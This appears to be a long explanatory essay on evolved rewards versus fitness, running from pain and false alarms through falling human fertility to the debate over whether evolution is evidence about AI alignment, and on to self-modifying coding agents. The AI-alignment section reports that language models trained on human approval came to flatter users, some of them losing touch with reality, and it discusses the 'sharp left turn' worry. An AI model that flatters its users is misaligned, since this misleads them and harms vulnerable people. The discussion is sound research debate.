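Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust an animal's tastes more easily than it can improve its beliefs. In their example, small genetic changes can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be vastly harder. Their model assumes that the creature interprets all its evidence by a single rule, which they admit is unrealistic. But the argument requires only that the creature's rules be too coarse for the variety of situations it meets.

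### Alarms that are usually false

So far, the creature's reward has made up for its ignorance or mistaken beliefs. Even with accurate beliefs, an evaluator that is usually wrong can be the best one if one of its two kinds of error does much more harm than the other. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept false alarms from burnt toast to be warned of every real fire.

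In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever:

probability of a lion × cost of an attack > cost of fleeing

Nesse measures the harm from fleeing and from being attacked in calories, as a stand-in for fitness. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack loses 10,000, so the animal should flee if the chance of a lion is more than 1%. Suppose it hears 100 noises, each with exactly a 1% chance of being a lion. Fleeing every time uses 10,000 calories. Staying put every time loses the same number on average, because one of the 100 noises can be expected to be a lion. At this threshold, it is acceptable for 99 in 100 alarms to be false.

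Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms is correct only for noises at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1%, and not for all responses as he writes. The animal also flees from noises that are more likely to be lions. If the chances range evenly from 1% to 21%, they average 11%, so 89% of its alarms are false. The threshold is higher when fleeing is less effective, rising to 2% if fleeing works only half the time.

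If an animal's alarm were tuned to be right as often as possible, the animal would flee only when a lion was more likely than not to be there. At a 30% chance of a lion, it would stay put and be right 70% of the time, but it would lose 3,000 calories on average to save 100.

An animal could follow Nesse's rule without false beliefs by correctly estimating the chance of a lion and weighing the consequences. A strong fear of faint noises can produce the same behaviour without the calculation. Nesse extends the argument to coughing, vomiting, fever and anxiety, and says it helps explain why doctors can often suppress these defences safely. Occasionally, suppressing them causes serious harm. For example, a patient can develop pneumonia after surgery if medicine suppresses their cough too much.

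### Life without pain

Pain punishes an animal for damage to its body long before the damage affects its reproduction. A few people are born unable to feel pain, usually because they inherited two faulty copies of a gene that pain-sensing nerves need. They can show what happens when a learner lacks this signal.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She later bit her tongue until it ulcerated. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot, but because she was not in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and took weeks to find the fracture. By age five, she had learned from other people not to bite her fingers.

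Instruction can replace some of what pain teaches, but it is a poor substitute while an injury is happening. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who had never felt pain. He often burned his fingers with his own cigarettes, though he presumably knew they were hot. By his thirties, repeated small injuries and painless fractures had deformed several of his joints.

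It is harder to tell how much pain adds to fitness. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* (Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that life expectancy is generally lower in the best-studied form of the condition. But people with this form also can't sweat, and some have intellectual disabilities, so the lack of pain may not be the only reason. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman with a form that also affects smell but no other sense. She had burns, relatively minor fractures and injuries to her tongue and eyes as a child, but she grew up and had a baby. But she had access to modern medicine, which her distant ancestors lacked.

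These cases show that too little pain is dangerous. They are weaker evidence for Nesse and Schulkin's (2019) claim, in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, that a good design includes a great deal of unnecessary pain. *The Consciousness of Pain* points out that oversensitivity to pain is far more common than its absence, and that this makes evolutionary sense because oversensitivity threatens survival less. That fits the smoke detector principle, but injury and disease can also make nerves oversensitive, so the difference in frequency could have other causes.

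Nesse and Schulkin think some chronic pain is pathological. Repeated damage lowers the threshold for pain, which is useful if the body part needs more protection. They suggest that the same mechanism may leave people vulnerable to pain that serves no purpose.

### A reward that matches fitness exactly

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) take the opposite approach in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that when many animals learn and evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what is good for the others, so an evolved reward has to keep changing too. They propose a fixed reward that always matches fitness, which they define as the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes.

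At each step, an agent's reward is the total of its genetic similarity to every living agent:

reward = Σ k(own genes, other agent's genes)

The function k is the share of genes two agents have in common. The agent itself adds 1 to the total, a relative with half the same genes adds 0.5, and an agent with none of them adds nothing. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with copies further in the future counting less.

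To calculate this reward, a program has to read the genes of the whole population at every step and predict how many copies will survive after the agent's death. Abrantes and colleagues estimate that number from the rewards the agent's living relatives can expect. No animal could do this, and the researchers say their method is possible only in a simulation. The reward also rises when a distant cousin reproduces, whether or not the agent helped, which makes credit assignment difficult.

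In one simulation, agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce once they have stored enough food. At first they attacked everyone, but later they began to spare their relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. These families also drove out families trained by a standard evolutionary algorithm, though that algorithm was not designed for a world in which competitors keep changing.

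These results show that a reward based on fitness can produce sophisticated behaviour, but the agents had an advantage that animals lack. They shared a neural network that kept learning from one simulated population to the next, so no agent had to learn everything in one short life. Even so, the researchers used a denser version of the reward in some experiments to speed up training. They also acknowledge that their reward may not be optimal in Singh's sense, even though it is always aligned with fitness. The two approaches are therefore compatible, because a reward can have the right goal and still be slow to learn from.

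### Design or error

The definition of an optimal reward suggests a way to tell a useful departure from fitness from a harmful one. A departure is useful if the same learner, in the same environments, would leave fewer descendants with a reward closer to fitness, and harmful if it would leave more. In the world with food and water, a thirst penalty of 0.04 is useful by this test, but a penalty that makes the agent drink instead of eating is harmful.

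The test applies to the reward as a whole, not to each decision that follows from it. An animal that flees from a harmless rustle has wasted 100 calories, but no change to its alarm would help if the alarm is already set at the best threshold for the information the animal has.

The best reward can change when the environment does. *Evolutionary psychiatry* argues that many human alarms are now oversensitive because modern life is much less dangerous than the conditions in which they evolved. If a rustle once meant a lion one time in 50, fleeing used 100 calories and avoided an average loss of 200. If it now means a lion one time in 5,000, fleeing still uses 100 calories but avoids an average loss of only 2. Similarly, a liking for sweetness became less useful once people could buy saccharin.

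A reward that suits a poorly informed learner can also cause errors once the learner knows more. The creature that underrated nuts needed to enjoy them, but if it learned their true value and went on enjoying them just as much, it would eat them too often. Someone who knows a lot about nutrition may be in this position, because the human taste for fat evolved in ancestors who knew much less.

Researchers can swap rewards in a simulation but rarely in an animal, so it is easy to defend any odd preference by imagining a limitation it might compensate for. Robson warns against such "just-so" stories. Samuelson and Swinkels show that discomfort at the sight of uneaten cashews could be useful, but they don't test whether it evolved for that reason. The evidence about pain is better because some mutations remove the signal and leave most of the learner intact, which is close to swapping the reward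 in a simulation.

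## Human reproduction: evolved desires, contraception and the dispute over AI

Contraception leaves sexual desire and pleasure in place but prevents the births that used to follow. Hundreds of millions of couples use it, so it is perhaps the largest known case in which what an animal's internal evaluators reward diverges from what raises its fitness. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence often cite the case but disagree about what it proves.

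### The desires that once led to children

Our ancestors could leave descendants without thinking about them, because sexual desire led to intercourse, which led fairly reliably to pregnancy. About 85 in 100 couples today who have regular sex without contraception conceive within a year.

Pregnancy was only a start, because a newborn dies unless adults feed and protect it for years. Attachment to infants motivated adults to provide that care. A baby's face and crying move most adults to pick it up, and the hormones of birth and nursing strengthen the response. Puppies can trigger it too, but giving some affection to a puppy reduced an adult's fitness far less than ignoring a baby did.

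Status worked less directly: a respected man usually had more allies and food, and often more wives. When Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi pooled data from 33 nonindustrial societies in 2016, they found that men of higher status had more reproductive success, with a correlation of about 0.19. Status accounted for only about 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success, but that is still enough for selection to act on over many generations.

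Jealousy guarded against reproductive losses. A man could unknowingly spend years raising another man's child, and a woman whose partner left could lose much of the food and protection her children needed. Cues such as a partner's attention to a rival trigger jealousy, so couples who use contraception still feel it. The evidence that jealousy evolved for this purpose is indirect, and the strength of the feeling varies between cultures.

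In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the writer Kaj Sotala (2023) adds to these a desire to have children for its own sake and a desire to look after children, including other people's. Sex alone was never enough to pass on genes, because someone also had to want to keep the baby alive.

### Sex without births

With typical use, about 7 in 100 women on the contraceptive pill become pregnant in a year, compared with about 1 in 1,000 women with an implant. A couple can satisfy sexual desire for decades and have no children, or only as many as they want.

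People limited the size of their families long before the pill. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when couples had little beyond withdrawal and abstinence. Infanticide is much older. Sotala quotes an anthropological survey which found that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Modern contraception made it far easier to have fewer children but doesn't explain why people want fewer.

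The world average has fallen from about five births per woman in 1950 to a little above two now, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) cites United Nations estimates that 136 countries and territories are below 2.1 in 2026, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. Only four countries and territories were below that level in 1950. South Korea is at 0.76, and at that rate each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. The US rate fell to 1.6 in 2024, and the rate in sub-Saharan Africa is still near four.

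Economists and the UN disagree about whether world fertility has dropped below replacement. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that it probably has, in an August 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that the replacement threshold varies. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* explains that it is 2.1 births per woman in rich countries, but that selective abortion and higher mortality among young women raise it to about 2.2 for the world. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* puts the world's present fertility at about the same level.

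The world's population will keep growing for a while because the large generations born earlier are now having children. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. By their figures, the fertility rate in 2025 was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, while Mexico's, at 1.51, was lower than that of white non-Hispanic women in the United States.

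All these are *period* rates, which add up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year. They can mislead when women delay having children. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year every year. The period rate will be 1.8 for as long as the delay continues. The *cohort* rate, the average number of children that women born in a given year eventually have, is what matters from one generation to the next. Delay accounts for some of the low period rates, but it can't explain why rates have stayed low for decades.

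### Why people have fewer children

Part of the fall in births involved little loss of fitness. In 1950 more than one child in five died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 now, so parents need fewer births to raise the same number of adults. Lower child mortality can account for a fall from five births per woman towards two, but not for a fall to 0.76.

Demographers usually also attribute falling fertility to contraception, longer schooling for women, later marriage, expensive housing and economic uncertainty. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that none of the usual mechanisms fits the data. They examined 236 countries since 1950 and found that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. This pattern is hard to explain if education or well-paid careers are the main cause. They conjecture instead that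 "modernity itself" makes having a third child burdensome and remaining childless easy.

Because children come in whole numbers, modest changes of this kind can change the average a lot. For example, if 15 of 100 women have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two, 20 have three and five have four, the average is 1.8. If those with three or four had stopped at two, the average would be 1.5. If, in addition, ten of the women with two had had none, it would be 1.3, though three-quarters of the women would still be mothers.

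"Modernity" is a loose term, and a conjecture this broad is hard to test. Commenting on the abstract, Marginal Revolution suggests that birth control, with long lags, may explain more than the paper allows, because it has been much harder to get in practice than its official availability implies. Spending money to raise birth rates has had little visible effect. South Korea spent about $270 billion on this over sixteen years, and its rate kept falling. In January 2026 China began taxing condoms at 13%.

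Whatever causes people to have fewer children, nothing in their experience corrects it. A couple who have one child instead of three may feel tired, short of money or content, but they feel no equivalent of hunger as their expected number of descendants drops.

### Carrying out adaptations

In 1990 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued that people are adaptation executors and do not strive for fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that solved a recurring problem for our ancestors. It responds to particular cues, even after those cues are no longer connected with fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea among people interested in AI with *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The essay gives the example of taste buds, which evolved when people often went hungry and now respond to cheap chocolate.

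Earlier researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. According to a comment on Nate Soares's 2022 essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, these models were a deliberate simplification, useful for predicting how animals forage or mate, and only the most naive researchers thought they described the brain.

Behaviour around sperm banks is good evidence for the newer view. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that sperm banks pay their donors. If men wanted as many descendants as possible, they would pay to donate, and clinics would have to ration places. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and didn't try.

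Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with circumstances, reply that people don't have to want fitness to act roughly as a fitness maximiser would in a wide range of settings, because their evolved mechanisms are flexible enough. Family size among foragers and farmers gives this claim some support. Foragers, who have to carry their children and feed them into their teens, generally have fewer than neighbouring farmers, whose children soon start to work.

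Researchers have also proposed that small modern families are an investment. Parents who divide their money among six children may end up with fewer grandchildren than parents who educate two, just as a bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer chicks. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 using four generations of family records for 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. Descendants of people with few children did better socially and economically, particularly if the family was already well off, but they did not have more children of their own. Small families therefore raised the descendants' status but lowered the founders' long-term fitness, as one would expect if parents respond to a proxy for fitness.

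### Does status still bring children?

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining wrote that the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology was the weak or reversed link between wealth and family size in modern societies. Later work has found more mixed results, with clear differences between men and women.

Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found in 2008 that British men born in 1958 had more children if they had higher incomes, mainly because poorer men were more often childless. Martin Kolk found a similar pattern in Sweden, where men born from 1940 to 1970 had more children if they earned more over their lives. Swedish women who earned more had fewer children in the older cohorts but more in the youngest. These are correlations, and some of the same qualities may attract both employers and partners.

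In a 1993 study of more than 400 men in Quebec, Daniel Pérusse used the men's reports of their sexual partners and how often they had sex to estimate how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception. Higher-status men would have caused more, yet they did not have more children. Self-reports about sex are unreliable, and men may inflate them. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if status still brought men more sexual opportunities but contraception kept those opportunities from leading to more births.

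### What selection favours now

Contraception changes which traits lead to children. Before it, someone indifferent to babies could still have eight children by having sex. Now a person who strongly wants children will usually have more of them than a person who only wants sex, so selection should favour the desire for children if some of the variation in it is genetic.

How fast depends on how much people vary and how much of the variation children inherit. If the environment stays the same, the gain in average family size is roughly:

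gain per generation = h² × V / m

Here m is the average number of children, V is the variance, and h² is the share of the variance that comes from genes whose effects add up. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in family size among British and Dutch women. If m and V are both 1.6, the gain is 0.1 × 1.6 / 1.6, or 0.1 of a child per generation. At that rate, a population would take five generations, or about 150 years, to rise from 1.6 to 2.1.

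The calculation gives an increase of about 6% per generation. According to an evolution textbook that Sotala quotes, an increase of a few per cent is expected in species generally, but changing environments, harmful mutations and other forces continually offset it. In humans, the effect of the changing environment clearly outweighs the increase. Fertility can drop by half a child within a single generation, which would undo five generations of gains from selection.

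Children also come to resemble their parents through upbringing, which speeds up this process. Jason Collins and Lionel Page modelled heritable fertility in 2019 and concluded that world population would grow larger than UN forecasts suggest, because children from big families make up a growing share of each generation. In a 2014 cultural model, Kolk and colleagues also found that fertility recovers if children tend to resemble their parents. But low fertility can persist in their model if new ways of life associated with small families keep appearing and attracting children from large ones.

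Commenters under Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) had the same argument. One expected high-fertility groups such as the Amish to eventually make up most of the world's population. Another replied that culture changes faster than genes, and that no group is immune to outside influence unless it isolates its members more than the rest of society may allow. Birth rates have recently fallen in religious as well as secular societies, which so far supports the second commenter.

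Selection favours any heritable trait that leads to more births, including a tendency to forget condoms, so it needn't produce a wish for children. The best genetic evidence concerns education and the timing of births. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that genetic variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders over most of the twentieth century, because carriers had fewer children and had them later. The change was about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, while actual schooling rose enormously. There is little direct evidence that genes for a stronger wish for children are becoming more common.

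### Humans as a warning about AI

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Developers train modern systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network so that its outputs score better, rather than writing in the goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares see a close parallel with natural selection, which also kept whatever worked, regardless of why.

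*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of their supplement, describes how squirrels came to hoard nuts. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to leave descendants would need to understand winter, starvation and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have had a brain capable of this, and mutation could much more easily produce a simple urge to bury nuts. By the time an animal can understand the goal of leaving descendants, it already has a collection of urges directed at other things.

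They argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever produces better scores soonest. Their current example is flattery. Training rewarded language models for answers that people approved of, and people may approve of an answer because it pleases them rather than because it helps. Some models kept flattering users who were losing touch with reality. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this with the human taste for sugar, a small error that technology made large.

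In a 2022 essay, Soares separates claims that critics tend to merge. One, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans don't literally optimise for fitness and often trade it for other things. Another is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. He considers the second claim debatable but thinks it is true, because small differences between two goals tend to grow when something pursues one of them to an extreme.

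Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even parents don't value fitness itself. They imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease, and they expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept it. If so, parents love their children and not their children's genes. The thought experiment is persuasive about what people care about, but answers to a hypothetical offer are weaker evidence than actual behavior, such as how people respond when a sperm bank opens nearby.

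### Which objective did evolution have?

Both sides accept most of the same facts, and much of their disagreement is about how to describe evolution. Cannell argues that if the objective is the number of copies of human genes, humans have done extremely well, because he estimates their population at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually turned a species away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out. On this view, contraception matters little, and an AI that served human goals as well as humans have spread their genes would be a great success.

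A critic in the thread objects that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whether or not the total grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by 30% once every member of the species has it. At first, carriers average 2.1 offspring and the others 2.0. When the gene is universal, everyone averages about 1.5, so the species is dying out.

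By that measure, a person who could have five children and chooses one is doing badly, however many other humans there are. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, which works against such genes in the long run, and that his conclusion holds under any reasonable measure. The critic answers that nearly all the selection happens within species. The critic is right about the biology. Cannell's point about the outcome doesn't depend on the biology, but it has other weaknesses. Human numbers rose mostly because fewer people died young, even as births per woman fell. One commenter defended Cannell by noting that world fertility was 2.3, safely above replacement, but three years later it is no longer safely above it. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, since very few species have come near human intelligence.

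Sotala rejects the idea that fitness was the objective. He imagines breeding moths for pale colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, there are 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, and the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Each original light copy has left an average of 45 copies and each dark one 32.5, and these averages are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, and it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness.

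*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness. If Sotala is right, evolution selected people for many particular traits, such as caring about their children, and most people still have those traits. In one survey he cites, 78% had children or wanted them. He concludes that human history is, if anything, weak evidence that trained goals persist as abilities grow.

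A critic replied that the traits selection favours aren't arbitrary. Dark moths became common in sooty cities because birds overlooked them, and pale moths returned when the air cleared. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so they are better candidates for the objective than either colour. The reply is convincing for wild moths, even though the arithmetic is the same as for the breeder's moths.

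Sotala then distinguished a weak claim, that a drive may have very different consequences when circumstances change, from a strong one, that people now behave in ways completely at odds with what evolution selected. He accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. The critic answered that the warning about AI requires only the weak claim. Infanticide among foragers is evidence against the strong claim, since it shows that people have always weighed children against other things, but it does little to undermine the weak one. Ancestral parents' choices must still have left an average of about two surviving children per woman over the long run, or the population would have died out, whereas the same weighing in South Korea now yields 0.76 births per woman.

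### Does training an AI resemble evolution?

Other disagreements are about facts rather than definitions. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for one to be evidence about the other. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical jump in an AI's abilities after which the goals from its training fail to carry over.

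Evolution shapes a person's mind only indirectly, by changing the genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself. Pope calculates that a brain, at a conservative two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once culture let humans pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Human abilities grew suddenly because nearly all of that learning had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep the result, so Pope sees no similar gain to be had from preserving what is learned.

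He applies the same reasoning to values. The warning treats humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into cities, but nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. A modern person's brain starts fresh and learns in a modern environment, so an ancestral forager and a modern office worker are products of two different training runs. A difference in their behaviour is to be expected, and it isn't evidence that a single trained system will change its behaviour in a new setting.

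Pope's argument holds for what people learn, but much less well for what they inherit. A modern child learns from scratch, but its learning is guided by an internal evaluator that ancestral conditions shaped, which includes a liking for sugar and, later, sexual desire. That evaluator passed into the modern environment without retraining, and it now rewards acts that no longer have the results they once had. The human case is therefore poor evidence about how learned behaviour carries over to new situations, but better evidence about what happens when a fixed evaluator guides a capable learner in an environment the evaluator was not selected for. How far it applies to an AI depends on whether the AI has anything that serves as such an evaluator.

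Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reached a related conclusion earlier in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. In humans, evolution is the outer algorithm and the brain's learning is the inner one. Byrnes expects programmers to design an AI's learning algorithm themselves, taking the role evolution played for the brain, so he would compare the AI's training with one person's lifetime of learning.

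Byrnes has also identified a disagreement about people that underlies the one about AI. In an answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), he writes that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm and its rewards. Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides give within-lifetime learning a smaller role and specific inherited adaptations a larger one, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. Evolution resembles gradient descent on a network fairly closely if it installed detailed behaviour, but Pope's objection has more force if it installed a learner and a handful of rewards. Evidence about infants, brains and cultural differences could in principle settle the question.

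In January 2025 Byrnes published a review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He granted that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thought the worry remained. Humans developed science and technology over thousands of years with no outside teacher to supply the data, by generating ideas, keeping those that held together and building on them. An AI that learned in this open-ended way could acquire abilities and options that its training never covered, with no guarantee that its motives would keep pace. Pope partly agrees. He sees two routes to very rapid AI progress and considers systems that gather and refine their own training data the riskier one, though he thinks the risk is manageable.

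In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares answered the objection that training an AI is unlike evolution. They agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they don't find this reassuring. They argue that evolution would almost certainly not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish, so nobody should expect a different process acting on a different kind of mind to produce them. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI will turn out like us. It also limits what we can infer about AI from the human case, because the more an outcome depends on the details of the process, the less it reveals about other outcomes.

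Both sides have turned to evidence from AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite flattery by these systems. Pope lists eight techniques for shaping a model's behaviour and eleven recent advances in capability. He proposes picking one from each list at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expects some interference, of a kind that ordinary engineering could fix.

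## AI programs that rewrite themselves and keep what scores well

Gradient descent adjusts a network by a rule that the developers wrote and the network can't alter. Some AI programs, by contrast, can edit their own code, including the code that produces the next edit. Like organisms, these programs need a way to judge whether each change is an improvement.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict test for self-modification, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the change is an improvement. The program starts with a method of solving problems and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The search routine looks for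 a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the program switches. The new code can replace any part of the old, including the search routine.

The program compares each rewrite with leaving its code alone, which includes continuing to search for a better rewrite. Suppose that one rewrite would bring 110 units of reward, but that the program could expect 120 by searching further. It must then pass over the first rewrite, even if its present code would earn only 100. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the program makes is the best one available, given its axioms and its resources.

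No animal can calculate the expected result of a change to itself before making it. The program still works towards a utility function that somebody wrote, so the chain of evaluators ends with the designer.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. A more practical limit is that the program can't use an improvement unless it finds the proof with the time and memory it has. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that even simple improvements are hard to prove. A tool for running tests would seem to help a program that writes software, but whether it does depends on how the program's language model was trained and on the tasks it faces, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

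### A test score in place of a proof

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine tries each edit and measures the result. It works on coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The agents edit the code around the language model, such as their tools and instructions, but the model itself stays the same.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. In each round it chooses a parent from the archive, with a probability proportional to:

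1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) ÷ (1 + c)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on a weight that rises with the share of test tasks it has solved and falls with the number of children it already has. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the first is over ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the first agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen if the second is still childless.

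The system then usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A second language model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, and the modified copy is its child. The system tests the child on ten tasks. If the child does well enough, it gets about 50 more, and in some runs the best agents go on to a test of 200. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score mainly affects how many children it will have.

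In the 2025 experiments, 80 rounds of self-modification raised the best agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a standard set of real open-source software problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent models start with far higher scores. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

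Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without an archive, so each new edit had to build on the latest working agent. The best score rose only from 20% to 23%. In the full system, the best agent's lineage twice included a child that scored lower than its parent. An archive lets a search follow such a lineage without abandoning the others.

The whole design relies on the assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is a reasonable guess, because editing an agent is a coding task. But the score measures an agent's current performance, and the search also requires an estimate of what that agent's descendants will be able to do.

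### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used completed searches to test whether an agent's score, which guided the search, predicted the best score that any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Some agents with mediocre scores had more successful descendants than some agents with high scores.

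Their remedy is to score a whole *clade*, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tests they took

Suppose agents A and B and their children each take ten tests. A passes six, and its two children pass three and two. B passes only four, but its two children pass six and seven. A has the higher score of its own, but B has the higher clade score, which combines an agent's results with those of its descendants: 17/30 (57%) to A's 11/30 (37%). The Huxley–Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to choose B as the next parent.

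The clade score's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid a circular comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant. These figures give more weight to agents whose clades had taken more tests. When every agent counts equally, the correlation rises to 0.87 on Polyglot but falls to 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 of the other two systems.

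Wang and colleagues define a clade's true value as the expected success rate of the best agent it will contain when the search ends. This is the closest parallel in AI to biological fitness, since it is an expectation about descendants. They prove that a search with access to this value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount.

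The parallel is limited because an organism's fitness depends on how many descendants it can expect, while a clade's value depends on how well its best member does on a test. The search algorithm also determines how many children an agent has, so an agent doesn't have to survive or find a mate. But the clade score, like reproductive success, has the weakness of arriving late. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score.

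The evidence that the new method finds better agents is weaker than the correlations. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new method found one that solved 34, while the Darwin Gödel Machine found one that solved 32. The two-task difference could easily be due to chance. The new method used less than half the computing time, partly because it creates and tests agents in parallel. After a longer search with 8,000 tests, Wang and colleagues tested the selected agent on 207 tasks that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original agent.

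In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed edit, and no agent can change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite this procedure too. This matters most outside coding, where an agent getting better at its task gives no reason to expect it to get better at editing itself.

### Does the failure guide the edit?

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the editor a failure so that it can make a useful change. Rising scores don't prove that showing the failure helps, because selection can improve a population even when the changes are undirected. Rong He (2026) separated the two explanations in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using an idea from Luria and Delbrück's experiment on resistant bacteria.

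The system picked the failure to show for each edit at random from the parent program's failures. If that failure guided the edit, the child program should have repaired it more often than the parent's other failures. The public records contained 145 edits that could be checked this way. Twelve of them (8.3%) repaired the failure shown, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6%, and the gap is small enough to be chance.

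The test would probably have detected a large effect. If showing a failure had raised its chance of repair by ten percentage points, the test would have detected the rise 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a rise of six points. The proposals were also rather generic. Three different failures from two software projects led to the same suggestion, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines.

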